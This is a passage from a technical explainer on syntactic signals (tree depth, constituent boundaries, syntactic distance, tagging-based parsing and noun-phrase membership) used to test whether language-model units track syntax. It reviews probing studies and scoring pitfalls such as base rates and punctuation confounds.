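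To compute it, number the branches below each node from right to left, starting at 0, and add up the numbers on the path from the top to the word. This is the same as counting the sisters still to come at every level:

$$Y(w) = \sum_{v} r(v),$$

where $v$ runs over the nodes on the path below the top, the word itself included, and $r(v)$ is the number of sisters to the right of $v$. Yngve's own example is "The man saw the boy", with depths 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0.

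The tokens in the running sentence get the values 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The first word, "The", has the highest value because four things are still to come: the noun, the relative clause, the main verb phrase and the full stop. "Cat" is among the two deepest words by constituent depth, but it gets only 2 here because only "slept" and the full stop remain. Many people would leave out the full stop, which lowers the value of every other word by one.

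The contrast is clearest in a sentence that keeps branching to the right:

| | She | said | he | knew | they | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent depth | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Yngve's depth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Constituent depth rises by three with each clause, but Yngve's depth never rises above 1. Yngve argued that this is why speakers can extend such sentences indefinitely, while sentences that keep adding material on the left soon become unusable. He proposed that spoken sentences stay within the span of human immediate memory, about seven items. The two counts correspond to different hypotheses about a model, one about how much structure encloses the current word and the other about how much the sentence still needs.

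Yngve's depth also depends on tree conventions. In a phrase with three parts, the first adds 2, whereas in a binary tree that branches to the right, no part adds more than 1. Yngve's depth also counts an empty category to the right of a word as still to come, so for this measure empty categories have to be removed before counting.

Clinical researchers use Yngve's scores to measure how complex a patient's speech is. *A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features* (Voleti, Liss and Berisha, 2019) describes them and an alternative by Frazier that gives more weight to embedded clauses. Frazier's method counts nodes upward from a word until it reaches one that isn't the leftmost child of its parent. The count is high mainly at words that begin several phrases, so it is more like a boundary signal than a measure of depth.

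### The depth of a whole sentence

Many studies that report "tree depth" measure the greatest depth anywhere in the sentence rather than the depth of each word. For the running sentence, this maximum is 6 by phrases and 4 by arcs. Because it describes the whole sentence, copying it to each token would give every token from "The" to the full stop the same value.

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) made this a standard test. A classifier receives one vector for a sentence and predicts the length of the longest path from the root of the sentence's tree to any word. Longer sentences have more room for nesting, so this maximum grows with sentence length, and a vector that encoded only the number of words would do fairly well. Conneau and colleagues therefore sampled the sentences to weaken the link between depth and length.

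In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) instead compared speech models with simple baselines. They used linear regression to predict each utterance's maximum constituent depth from the models' activations, averaged over the utterance, then ran the same regression on the word count alone and on the unordered words. From the comparison with the unordered words, they concluded that most of the syntactic information in the speech models is tied to the particular words.

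Success on either test is only weak evidence about single tokens. The maximum depth could be recoverable from activations averaged over the sentence even if no unit is higher on "cat" than on "slept". Sentence length can also affect per-token scores. Words in long sentences are deeper on average, so a unit whose activation differs between long and short sentences would correlate with depth even if it didn't track depth within a sentence. Subtracting each sentence's mean from both the activation and the signal removes this effect.

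### The depth probe

The best-known test of per-token depth comes from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They are better known for a probe that recovers the distance between two words in a dependency tree, but they trained a second probe for dependency depth. It multiplies a word's vector $h_i$ by a matrix $B$ and takes the squared length of the result. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, write out the quantity that training minimises for a sentence of $s$ words:

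$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_i \Big|\, d_i - \lVert B h_i \rVert^2 \,\Big|,$$

where $d_i$ is the dependency depth of word $i$. A perfect probe would shrink the vector of "slept" to zero and give "the" (5) a squared length of 4.

Hewitt and Manning scored depth predictions on Penn Treebank sentences in two ways. The first score is the share of sentences in which the root has the smallest predicted depth. The second is the rank correlation between true and predicted depth within a sentence, averaged over sentences of 5 to 50 words. Because words are ranked within each sentence, sentence length can't inflate the correlation.

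| What the probe received | Root found (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A chain from left to right, no model | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same vectors, averaged with their neighbours | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same vectors after an untrained network layer | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

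The trained models clearly outperform the baselines, but the baselines also score high. Vectors that carry no information about context already reach 0.56, presumably because verbs tend to be shallow and determiners deep. Mixing in context through random weights raises this to 0.75, so training accounts for the rise from 0.75 to 0.89. By the same comparison, a unit with a rank correlation of 0.5 with dependency depth would be unremarkable. Finding the root separates the trained models from the baselines better.

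The depth probe and a hypothesis function also test different claims. The probe uses squared length, which combines many directions. In a two-dimensional projected space, for example, words at depth 4 can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 2, so their values on the first axis can be anything from −2 to 2. The probe could therefore be perfect even if neither axis correlated with depth. So the 2019 result doesn't imply that any neuron or latent rises with depth.

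The distance probe finds which words are linked but not which word in each pair is the head. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* also used the depth probe to identify the head, which is the shallower word of each pair.

### Depth in newer models

Later probing studies have concentrated on distances and heads. Chen and Chin, for example, trained their probes only on distances. The evidence since 2019 about depth in parse trees is therefore mostly indirect.

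The most useful evidence is from Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025), who measured how often probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large recovered a dependency arc, depending on the depth of its head. Accuracy fell as the head got deeper, and at depth 10 the probes did about as well as the models' raw activations without a probe. Arc length could explain the fall, so they also built sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves" and tested only the innermost subject and verb, "fox protects", which are always adjacent. Accuracy still dropped with more nesting.

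The cause may be the models, which might represent deep structure less clearly, or the probes, which are trained on few deeply embedded words. In either case, a unit's match with depth may hold only for shallow words.

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) probed for depth directly in older Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, though their trees weren't parse trees. The prompt described a small binary tree with numbered nodes, and the model had to give the path from one node to another. A linear regression then predicted each node's depth from the activations at its number in the answer. Unlike Hewitt and Manning's probe, this one fits a single direction along which activations rise with depth, which is what a hypothesis function assumes.

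Such a direction existed, and training on five separate parts of the data gave nearly the same direction each time. It transferred poorly to deeper trees. After training on trees with one or two levels below the root, the correlation on trees with three or four levels was only about 0.2 to 0.3, while the distance probe transferred much better. Dawes and colleagues suggest that depth needs a stable reference to the root, whereas distance can be read from two nearby nodes.

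Their other results complicate that explanation. Depth was far easier to recover than distance on questions about leaves and common ancestors in trees (correlations of 0.91 and 0.37), and also easier in the solution steps for maths problems (0.49 and 0.29 in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model). Depth may be fragile mainly when the range of depths changes. Removing the directions they had found reduced the models' accuracy, but the main test removed the distance and depth directions together, so it doesn't show that the models rely on depth in particular.

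A good fit is also weak evidence that a model handles grammar well. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained distance and head probes on 32 open-weight models and compared the probes' scores with how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Across the full set of sentence pairs, no probe's score significantly predicted the models' accuracy. They did not test depth probes, but nothing suggests that those would predict accuracy any better.

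The transfer problem has a counterpart for single units. Most words are shallow, so a unit whose mean activation rises from depth 1 to 4 and then stays flat can still correlate highly with depth. Plotting the mean activation at each depth, with the number of words at each point, would show that the unit distinguishes the shallow levels but not the deeper ones.

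## Constituent boundaries: where phrases and clauses open and close

Constituent depth changes between two neighbouring words only if a constituent ends at the left word or begins at the right one. The signal "opens" is the number of constituents that begin at a word, and "closes" is the number that end at it.

| | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
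| Opens | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Closes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

"The" begins the whole sentence, the full subject and the noun phrase "The dog". "Cat" ends "the cat", the VP and the S of the relative clause, the SBAR and the full subject. If $o_i$ and $c_i$ are the opens and closes of word $i$, the bracket counter for constituent depth $d_i$ becomes

$$d_{i+1} = d_i - c_i + o_{i+1}.$$

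### Counts, yes/no values and labels

A yes/no version of either signal records only whether at least one constituent begins or ends at a word. It suits scoring by precision, recall and F1, but it loses much of the detail in the close counts. "That" ends a single one-word phrase and "cat" ends five phrases, including the whole subject, yet both get a yes. In the running sentence, the count and the yes/no version correlate at 0.83 for opens but only 0.57 for closes.

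The count has the opposite problem, because a few words dominate it. A hypothetical unit that is active only on "cat" would correlate at 0.95 with the count of closes and at 0.29 with the yes/no version. Such a unit might count closing brackets, or it might just detect the end of a long subject. Its mean activation on words with one, two, three and more closes would help distinguish the two, since a counter's activation should rise at each step.

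One-word phrases inflate the yes/no version of closes. In Penn-style trees, a pronoun such as "he" is a noun phrase by itself, so it both begins and ends a constituent. A unit that only detects pronouns would therefore get some credit for detecting phrase ends. In the running sentence, excluding one-word phrases removes the closes at "that" and "slept" and keeps those at "dog", "cat" and the full stop.

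Either signal can also be restricted to one label. Two noun phrases open at "The" and one at "the", while verb phrases open at "chased" and "slept". Labels make a hypothesis more specific, but they can bring it closer to a hypothesis about part of speech. Most English verb phrases begin with a verb or an auxiliary, so a unit that responds to the start of a verb phrase is hard to distinguish from one that responds to verbs.

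### Where a clause opens

Constituency and dependency trees mark clause starts differently. In the running sentence, the relative clause opens twice under Penn labels, as an SBAR at "that" and as an S at "chased". In the dependency tree, it opens once, at "that", the leftmost word in the subtree of "chased" (the verb and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly). A unit active on "The" and "that" would match the dependency version perfectly, but its recall would be only 2/3 if every S and SBAR counted.

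The same double opening appears in the data that *Introduction to the CoNLL-2001 Shared Task* describes, which come from a competition in finding clauses automatically. The organisers took the clauses from the Penn Treebank, replaced every clause label with S and set three tasks: find the starts, find the ends and find complete clauses. In their example, "Coach them in handling complaints so that they can resolve problems immediately", clauses start at "Coach", "handling", "so" and "they". The clause starting at "so" was originally labelled SBAR, and the one starting at "they" is the S inside it. *Memory-Based Shallow Parsing* used these data and began by predicting opening and closing brackets regardless of depth, which amounts to two yes/no signals.

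Merging each SBAR with the S directly inside it removes the extra start at "they", and the one at "chased" in the running sentence. Infinitives, reduced relatives and coordination need further decisions. The following rule works on a UD tree:

1. Select the root and every word whose relation is `csubj`, `ccomp`, `advcl` or `acl`, including subtypes such as `acl:relcl`. Select a word with the relation `xcomp` only if it is a verb or has a form of "be" attached as a copula. This leaves out "tired" in "He looks tired".
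2. Select a word with the relation `conj` if it has a subject of its own.
3. From each selected word, step left for as long as the next word belongs to its subtree. Mark the last word reached, but skip any punctuation at that edge, and skip the conjunction if the word came from step 2.

Step 3 moves one word at a time because a question word can depend on a distant verb. In "What did she think he ate?", the embedded clause begins at "he", but the leftmost word in the subtree of "ate" is its object, "What". Stepping left from "ate" reaches "he" and stops at "think".

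| Example | An S or SBAR opens at | The rule marks |
|---|---|---|
| The dog that chased the cat slept | The, that, chased | The, that |
| She wants to leave | She, to | She, to |
| The dog I saw slept | The, I (twice) | The, I |
| The cat chased by the dog slept | The | The, chased |
| Dogs bark and cats purr | Dogs (twice), cats | Dogs, cats |
| Dogs bark and chase cats | Dogs | Dogs |
| Coach them in handling complaints | Coach, handling | Coach, in |

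Two of these differences remain after merging. "Chased by the dog" is a reduced relative, with no relative word or finite verb. The Penn Treebank labels it a VP, while UD treats it as a clause. UD also attaches "in" to "handling" as a marker of the clause, so the rule marks the preposition. Neither analysis is simply correct. If a unit's score depends on which analysis the signal follows, the words to inspect are those where the two disagree.

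### Finite, infinitival and bare clauses

A yes/no signal for clause opening ignores clause type, but Chen and Chin's question triples suggest that models distinguish between types. The embedded clause is bare after "see" (with neither "to" nor tense), infinitival after "expect" and finite after "think". The probe distance between the embedded subject and its verb was longer in the infinitival clause than in the bare one, which word order could explain because "to" separates "him" from "eat". The distance was shorter in the finite clause than in the bare one, and word order can't explain that difference because the subject and verb are adjacent in both.

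The main verbs also differ in meaning, so Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The distance was again larger in the infinitival clause at most layers in all 13 models. The median difference was between 0.19 and 0.39, on distances of about 2 to 3. The distance was shorter in finite clauses for all 20 embedded verbs in 11 of the models and for at least 18 in the other two, so the effect didn't depend on a few common verbs.

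That left grammatical agreement as an explanation, since only the finite clause combines a subject form such as "he" with a tensed verb. To test this, Chen and Chin kept the words of a question fixed and replaced the model's activation at the main verb with the activation from a question of the other type. If agreement is the explanation, a finite verb's activation should move the embedded subject and verb closer together and the question word and embedded subject further apart, and an infinitival verb's activation should do the reverse. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, while swaps between verbs of the same class had no consistent effect. In Qwen3-4B, a finite verb's activation moved the embedded subject and verb further apart, contrary to the prediction.

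This is fairly strong evidence that the main verb affects how these models represent the clause after it, at least in English and in base models of up to 27 billion parameters. It is less direct about boundaries, because the experiment measured distances between words and didn't test for a unit that responds where a clause opens. Still, clause openings are easy to split into finite, infinitival and bare versions, since UD records the form of each verb. Without this split, a unit that responds only to finite clauses would look like a poor detector of clauses in general.

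Where a clause opens can also depend on its type. In "expect him to eat", Chen and Chin treat "him" as the subject of "eat", so the clause opens at "him". They note that another analysis attaches "him" to the main verb. English UD treebanks generally follow that analysis for "expect", so the rule above marks "to" instead.

### Signals on the gap between two words

Some boundary signals describe the gap between two words. Shared depth is the number of phrasal nodes that contain both a word and the next word. It equals $d_i - c_i$, the depth that remains after the closing brackets at word $i$, and also $d_{i+1} - o_{i+1}$. The last word of a sentence has no next word, so its value is missing.

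Syntactic distance measures roughly the opposite, the size of the boundary in the gap. Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, introduced it as a number that a language model could learn for each pair of neighbouring words without seeing any trees. Du, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling*, compute it from an existing tree. They make the tree binary, branching to the right, and give every word the value 1. Each node then gets

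$$d_P = \max(d_L, d_R) + 1,$$

where $d_L$ and $d_R$ are the values of its two children. The distance for a gap is the value of the lowest node that contains the words on both sides.

*Better, Faster, Stronger Sequence Tagging Constituent Parsers* (Vilares, Abdou and Søgaard, 2019) applies the same idea to non-binary trees, starting from 0 at the words. The table gives both versions for the running sentence, after merging the inner S with its VP and removing one-word phrases. Shared depth is calculated on the tree as it stands.

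| | The / dog | dog / that | that / chased | chased / the | the / cat | cat / slept | slept / . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared depth | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Syntactic distance, tree not binary | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Syntactic distance, binary tree | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Shared depth and the non-binary distance correlate at −0.85 here. They differ most clearly inside the two short noun phrases, "The dog" and "the cat". Both have a distance of 1, because no smaller phrase encloses either pair of words, but their shared depths are 3 and 6. The shared depths differ because they depend on how much structure lies above the shared node, while syntactic distance depends on how much lies below it.

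Making the tree binary changes the distance at the last gap. The extra node groups "slept" with the full stop, so the distance drops from the highest value in the sentence to the lowest. Removing punctuation before computing the signal avoids this but leaves that gap without a value.

Splitting the sentence at its largest values, then repeating within each part, rebuilds the grouping from the non-binary distances. The two 5s separate "The dog that chased the cat", "slept" and the full stop. The 4 then separates "The dog" from the relative clause, and so on. Du and colleagues point out that only the order of the values matters, so different sets of numbers can represent the same tree. A single unit could preserve that order perfectly with quite different spacing between values, so rank correlation within each sentence is a sensible score for testing it.

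Du and colleagues also trained a recurrent language model to predict treebank distances along with the next word. On one version of the Penn Treebank, its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell from 56.2 to 55.7. The gain is small, perhaps because the model had already learned most of the useful structure without the trees, or because the distances help little with predicting words.

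Software also differs in which word it stores these values on. Shared depth usually goes on the word to the left of the gap, but Shen and colleagues' 2017 model puts syntactic distance on the word to the right. Comparing a unit with both placements avoids mistaking this choice for a property of the model.

### Parsing by tagging

Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2018), in *Constituent Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, used shared depth to write a whole phrase-structure tree as one tag per word. A program that predicts the tags has then parsed the sentence. Their method has four steps:

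1. Merge each chain of single-child nodes. The inner S and its VP become one node, S+VP. A phrase that contains only one word comes out of the tree, and its label goes into a separate part of that word's tag.
2. For every word except the last, count the nodes that it shares with the next word.
3. Record the label of the lowest shared node.
4. Replace each count with its change from the previous count. This step is optional, but it greatly reduces the number of different tags.

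| | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nodes after merging | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Change | +3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Label of lowest shared node | NP | NP | SBAR | S+VP | NP | S | S |
| One-word phrase | | | WHNP | | | | VP |

The changes in the tags represent opening or closing brackets. The +3 opens three brackets before "The", the −1 closes one after "dog", each +1 opens one before its word, and the −4 closes four after "cat". Any bracket still open closes at the end of the sentence.

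This works because no word in the merged tree both begins and ends a constituent. Only one-word phrases would allow that, and step 1 removed them. Openings and closings therefore never cancel at a word, and a change in the count gives the number of one or the other.

The tags also include the label of every remaining node. Each of these nodes has at least two children, so it is the lowest node shared by the last word of its first child and the first word of its second, and its label appears in at least one tag. For example, the tag for "that" contains the label SBAR. The merged labels and the separate entries for one-word phrases restore the chains, completing the original tree.

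Any such code needs this special treatment for single-child chains because they put no limit on the number of nodes in a tree. If every node has two or more children, a tree over $n$ words has at most $n-1$ phrasal nodes, so each can be assigned its own gap between words.

You can't recover the tree from most single signals. "She gave her dog biscuits" can mean that the dog received biscuits or that a woman received dog biscuits. The noun phrases after the verb are "her dog" and "biscuits" in the first reading, and "her" and "dog biscuits" in the second. The constituent depths are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 either way, so a unit that followed depth perfectly would have the same values for both. Shared depth differs at "dog", where it is 2 in the first reading and 3 in the second.

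The opens count shows where each phrase starts but not where it ends, and the closes count shows only the ends. Together they determine all the brackets, but not their labels. Shared depth or non-binary syntactic distance alone is enough to recover how the words are grouped, also without labels.

### What models reveal through these tags

Because the tags determine a tree, a probe that predicts them can be scored like a parser. Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020), in *Parsing as Pretraining*, kept each model's word vectors fixed and trained a single linear layer to choose a tag for each word from that word's vector alone. They then repeated the test with a stronger decoder, a two-layer recurrent network that reads the whole sentence in both directions. These are the F1 scores over phrases on the Penn Treebank:

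| Word vectors | Linear layer | Recurrent decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one fixed vector per word | 32.9 | 80.7 |
| FastText, one learned vector per word | 41.4 | 89.0 |
| ELMo | 69.7 | 92.5 |
| BERT | 78.2 | 92.2 |

With the linear layer, BERT scores 45 points higher than random vectors. With the recurrent decoder, the lead falls to under 12 points, and ELMo scores slightly higher than BERT. The decoder can work out much of the tree from the words by itself, so its score is weak evidence of what the vectors contain, and the linear layer is the better test.

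The random vectors still reach 32.9 with that layer, even though they encode the word but nothing about its context. This baseline is especially useful for boundary signals because some words begin or end phrases nearly everywhere they occur.

The F1 scores don't measure shared depth separately. Each tag combines a change in shared depth with a node label and any one-word phrase, and the probe has to get the combination right. An error in one change also shifts the counts that follow it, so a single wrong tag can damage several phrases. Predicting the count and scoring it word by word would test more directly whether a vector contains shared depth.

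Vilares and colleagues (2019) analyzed an earlier tagging parser and found that large closings were the hardest part. The parser predicted negative changes less accurately than positive ones, and its accuracy fell further as more brackets closed at once. These cases are also rare and varied. The Penn Treebank training data contain 1,423 different tags, and 58% of them occur five times or fewer.

To fix this, they recorded some large closings by the number of nodes that remain open, counted from the top of the tree. At "cat", the change is −4 in the merged tree, and one node remains open. If the subject had another level of nesting, the change would be −5 or lower, but one node would still remain open. A unit in a language model may likewise respond either to how much has just closed or to how little remains open, and only sentences with subjects of different depths can distinguish the two.

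In 2025, Ezquerro and colleagues compared network designs using the 2018 tags and another tagging scheme. On the Penn Treebank, a fine-tuned bidirectional transformer, XLM-RoBERTa, reached 94.88 F1, close to the 95.59 of a conventional parser. Adding a second network that tries to spot wrong tags raised the score to 94.96. A diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines its tags in steps, reached 92.76. Mamba-2, a pretrained non-transformer model that reads from left to right, reached only 63.16, even though it assigned parts of speech with 97.33% accuracy.

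Mamba-2 and XLM-RoBERTa differ in size and pretraining as well as in reading direction, so recurrent networks trained from scratch give a cleaner comparison. Those that read from left to right scored 59.36, against 70.68 for those that read both ways, and the averages over ten treebanks were 57.67 and 75.54. The gap is partly due to the tag, which depends on the next word. All these networks were trained on the task, so the scores measure how well each design can learn the tags, not what a language model represents without such training.

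Even good taggers often produced sequences that correspond to no tree. On the Penn Treebank, the XLM-RoBERTa tagger produced valid sequences for only 80.76% of sentences, and the version with the second network raised this to 82.13%. The parser has to repair the rest. High accuracy on individual boundaries therefore doesn't guarantee that the boundaries fit together, and the same may be true of a group of units that appears to encode openings and closings.

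### Function words and punctuation as rivals

A unit could score well on opens by detecting a short list of function words, without tracking phrases at all. English phrases often begin with a determiner ("the"), a preposition ("in") or a complementiser (a word such as "that" which introduces a clause), while a noun after a determiner usually doesn't open a phrase. According to Shen and colleagues' 2017 paper, Roark and Hollingshead found that local information is enough to identify many words that begin or end constituents.

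The most useful sentences have the same word opening different things. "That" opens a clause in "the dog that slept" but a noun phrase in "that dog slept". "Dogs" opens the sentence and its subject in "Dogs bark" but opens nothing in "The dogs bark". A unit that tracks opens should respond to that difference. The first word of a sentence needs care for other reasons, so it helps to include "I think dogs bark", where "dogs" comes later but still opens a clause and a noun phrase. General controls for word identity apply to every signal, but these pairs target boundaries specifically.

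For closes, the main rival is punctuation. English clauses tend to put their longest parts last, so many phrases end together just before a comma or full stop. Consider two sentences with the same words:

- The dog that chased the cat slept.
- The dog chased the cat that slept.

In the first sentence, five constituents close at "cat" and one at "slept". In the second, these counts are reversed. A unit that predicts the full stop would be active on "slept" in both sentences, while a unit that tracks constituent closings should be most active on "cat" in the first and "slept" in the second.

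Another test is to delete a comma. In "When the dog slept, the cat left", the verb phrase, the S and the SBAR all end at "slept". They still end there without the comma, so a unit that stops responding when the comma is deleted was probably using it or the expectation of it. In a left-to-right model, the activation at "slept" can't depend on the comma after it, but the activation at the next token can.

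In Penn-style trees, the full stop closes the top S, so the yes/no version of closes is yes at the end of nearly every written sentence, and a full-stop detector would be right each time. Removing punctuation from the tree before counting moves that last closing to the final word, so "slept" in the running sentence goes from one close to two. The punctuation tokens can then be left out of the score.

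Language models appear to have such detectors. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, examined 36,864 latents from a late layer of SmolLM2, a small model. For each latent, they collected the 16 highest-activating contexts from 1.7 million sentences, and GPT-5 mini wrote a short description. One latent's description mentions sentence-ending patterns such as full stops and ellipses, another covers a range of sentence-boundary markers, and others concern dashes and list markers.

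These descriptions still need testing, because they are based only on the highest activations, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler did not score the latents on ordinary running text. A latent described as marking sentence ends may also be active on the full stops in "Dr." and "3.5", where no sentence ends. Comparing its activation on those full stops and at real sentence ends would show whether it responds to the character or to the boundary.

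*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) measured how Qwen3-4B's activations moved from word to word in English stories. At the last word of a sentence, nearby activations varied in more dimensions than elsewhere, and the path through successive words was straightest. The largest jump between neighbouring activations and the peak in surprisal (how improbable each word was under the model) both came one step later, at the start of the next sentence.

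He and colleagues then asked whether gradual changes could explain this. They predicted each measure from the number of unresolved dependencies, the difficulty of completing dependencies, how poorly the word's meaning fitted the preceding words, the word's position and the story. Adding a yes/no value for whether the word ended the sentence improved the predictions considerably for the shape of the path and the number of dimensions, but only slightly for surprisal. So the model's activations change at sentence ends in a way that these gradual factors don't explain.

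The change may not be syntactic, because sentences in written stories nearly always end with a full stop or similar mark. He and colleagues acknowledge that the yes/no value may stand in for other properties of sentence endings. They studied one model, and only the ends of sentences. A phrase or clause that ends mid-sentence, like the relative clause before "slept", would be a harder test.

An experiment by He and colleagues suggests one way to reduce the influence of punctuation. Fifty listeners marked boundaries in recordings of spontaneous speech while following transcripts with no sentence punctuation. They marked boundaries more often where fewer dependencies remained unresolved, even after the researchers accounted for grammatical cues and prosodic ones such as pauses and pitch. A language model could be given the same kind of text. If a unit still responded at the ends of clauses,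 it would be hard to argue that it only detects punctuation. A weaker response would be hard to interpret, because unpunctuated transcripts are unusual input.

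## Span membership: whether a word is inside a given kind of phrase

Span membership covers every word in a phrase, including those between the edges marked by the opens and closes signals. Choosing a phrase type isn't enough to determine each word's value, because one noun phrase can contain another.

### What "inside a noun phrase" can mean

The running sentence has three noun phrases (NPs): "The dog", "the cat" and the full subject, which contains the other two. Being inside a noun phrase can mean being in any NP, in a smallest NP (one that contains no other NP) or in a largest NP (one that no other NP contains).

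| Inside | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any NP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A smallest NP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A largest NP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The "any" and "largest" rules give every word the same value, because each NP is either a largest NP or inside one. They differ only if the signal also records where phrases begin. In that case, the "largest" rule records one start, at "The", and omits the start of "the cat".

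"Any" is harder for a unit to match than "smallest". A unit can match the smallest NPs fairly well by responding to determiners, adjectives and nouns, but to match "any" it has to stay active on the verb "chased" too, because the relative clause is part of the subject.

Another option is to count a word as inside an NP if the lowest phrase above it is an NP. This agrees with "smallest" in the running sentence, but not in "the dog's tail". The outer NP there contains the NP "the dog's", so it isn't a smallest NP, and the "smallest" rule excludes "tail" even though it is the main noun. The lowest-phrase rule includes "tail" because the lowest phrase above it is the outer NP.

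### Begin, inside and outside tags

*Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (Ramshaw and Marcus, 1995) marks the smallest noun phrases with one tag per word. I means inside a noun phrase, O means outside, and B marks the first word of a noun phrase that directly follows another one. In "gave the dog a bone", "a" is tagged B because tagging all four words after "gave" as I would merge two phrases into one. The paper avoids the problem with "tail" by starting a new phrase at the possessive "'s".

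Many later programs put B on the first word of every phrase and add the phrase type. *Transformation-Based Learning in the Fast Lane* uses this version, with tags such as B-NP and I-NP.

| | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 tags | I | I | B | O | I | I | O | O |
| Later tags | B-NP | I-NP | B-NP | B-VP | B-NP | I-NP | B-VP | O |

In both rows, "that" is tagged as a noun phrase by itself. Ramshaw and Marcus treated relative words the same way, so their program learned to put B on "who" after a noun phrase. If only the label NP counts as a noun phrase, and not WHNP, "that" gets O.

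These tags can't express nesting because each word has one tag and so belongs to at most one phrase. "The" begins both "The dog" and the full subject, but it can have only one B-NP tag. The tags for "saw the man with the telescope" are also the same whether the man has the telescope or the viewer does. But every sequence of these tags corresponds to some set of phrases, after small repairs such as reading an I after an O as a B. Brackets, by contrast, have to pair up, and tags that encode whole trees often don't form a valid tree.

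### Counting the phrases of one type

Label-specific depth is the number of phrases of one type that contain a word. If $d_L(i)$ is this count for label $L$ at word $i$, membership in any phrase of that type is

$$m_L(i) = 1 \text{ if } d_L(i) \ge 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

| Phrases above the word | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
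| NP | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| VP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SBAR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| WHNP | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A word's counts across all phrase types add up to its constituent depth. The counts also preserve nesting, which chunk tags lose. In "the man with the telescope", the NP counts are 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2 if the man has the telescope, and 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 if someone used the telescope to see him.

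A unit's activity can correlate highly with the NP count without tracking it. In the running sentence, the count correlates at 0.87 with membership in any NP and at 0.90 with membership in a smallest NP, although the two kinds of membership correlate at only 0.58 with each other. The sentence "The dog slept" helps to distinguish the count from membership, because "The dog" is a smallest NP there but has a count of 1 instead of 2. A unit that tracks the count should be less active on "The dog" there than in the running sentence.

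### Base rates

Most words of ordinary English are inside some NP or VP. In the running sentence, only the full stop is outside both, so a unit that is active on every token would have precision 7/8, recall 1 and F1 0.93 for "inside an NP or VP". Membership in any NP has a base rate of 6/8, which is still high enough to mislead:

| Hypothetical unit, scored on "inside any NP" | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
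|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on every word | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | undefined |
| Active at random on half of the words (expected) | 0.75 | 0.50 | about 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Active on the smallest NPs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The unit that is always active carries no information, yet it has a higher F1 than the smallest-NP unit and the same accuracy. If a share $p$ of the words is inside a phrase of the given type and a unit is active at random on a share $q$ of the words, its precision is about $p$, its recall about $q$ and its F1 about $2pq/(p+q)$. This F1 is highest at $q = 1$, so the chance level for F1 is $2p/(1+p)$.

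Scoring the rarer answer also helps. Suppose the label is "outside every NP", which is true of "slept" and the full stop, and we treat each unit as predicting "outside" wherever it is inactive. The smallest-NP unit then has precision 0.5, recall 1 and F1 0.67. The unit that is always active never predicts "outside", so its recall and F1 are 0.

Ramshaw and Marcus had the same problem with real text. Their baseline gave each word the most common tag for its part of speech, and 94.5% of its tags were correct. But only 78.2% of the noun phrases it marked were correct from first word to last, and it found only 81.9% of the true ones. After training on 200,000 words, their program got 97.4% of tags right, up about 3 points, while its precision on whole phrases rose nearly 14 points to 91.8%. A unit that seems to track noun phrases should therefore also be scored on whole phrases, by checking that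 it is active on every word of the phrase and inactive on the words on either side.

Because the baseline reaches 94.5%, a detector that seems to track the smallest NP could plausibly be tracking part of speech instead. Language models do contain part-of-speech detectors. Sun and colleagues used part-of-speech categories to predict when frequently active latents were on, and for many latents in early layers the AUC was about 0.8. AUC scores yes/no predictions, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Nouns were among the better predictors, and verbs were weaker.

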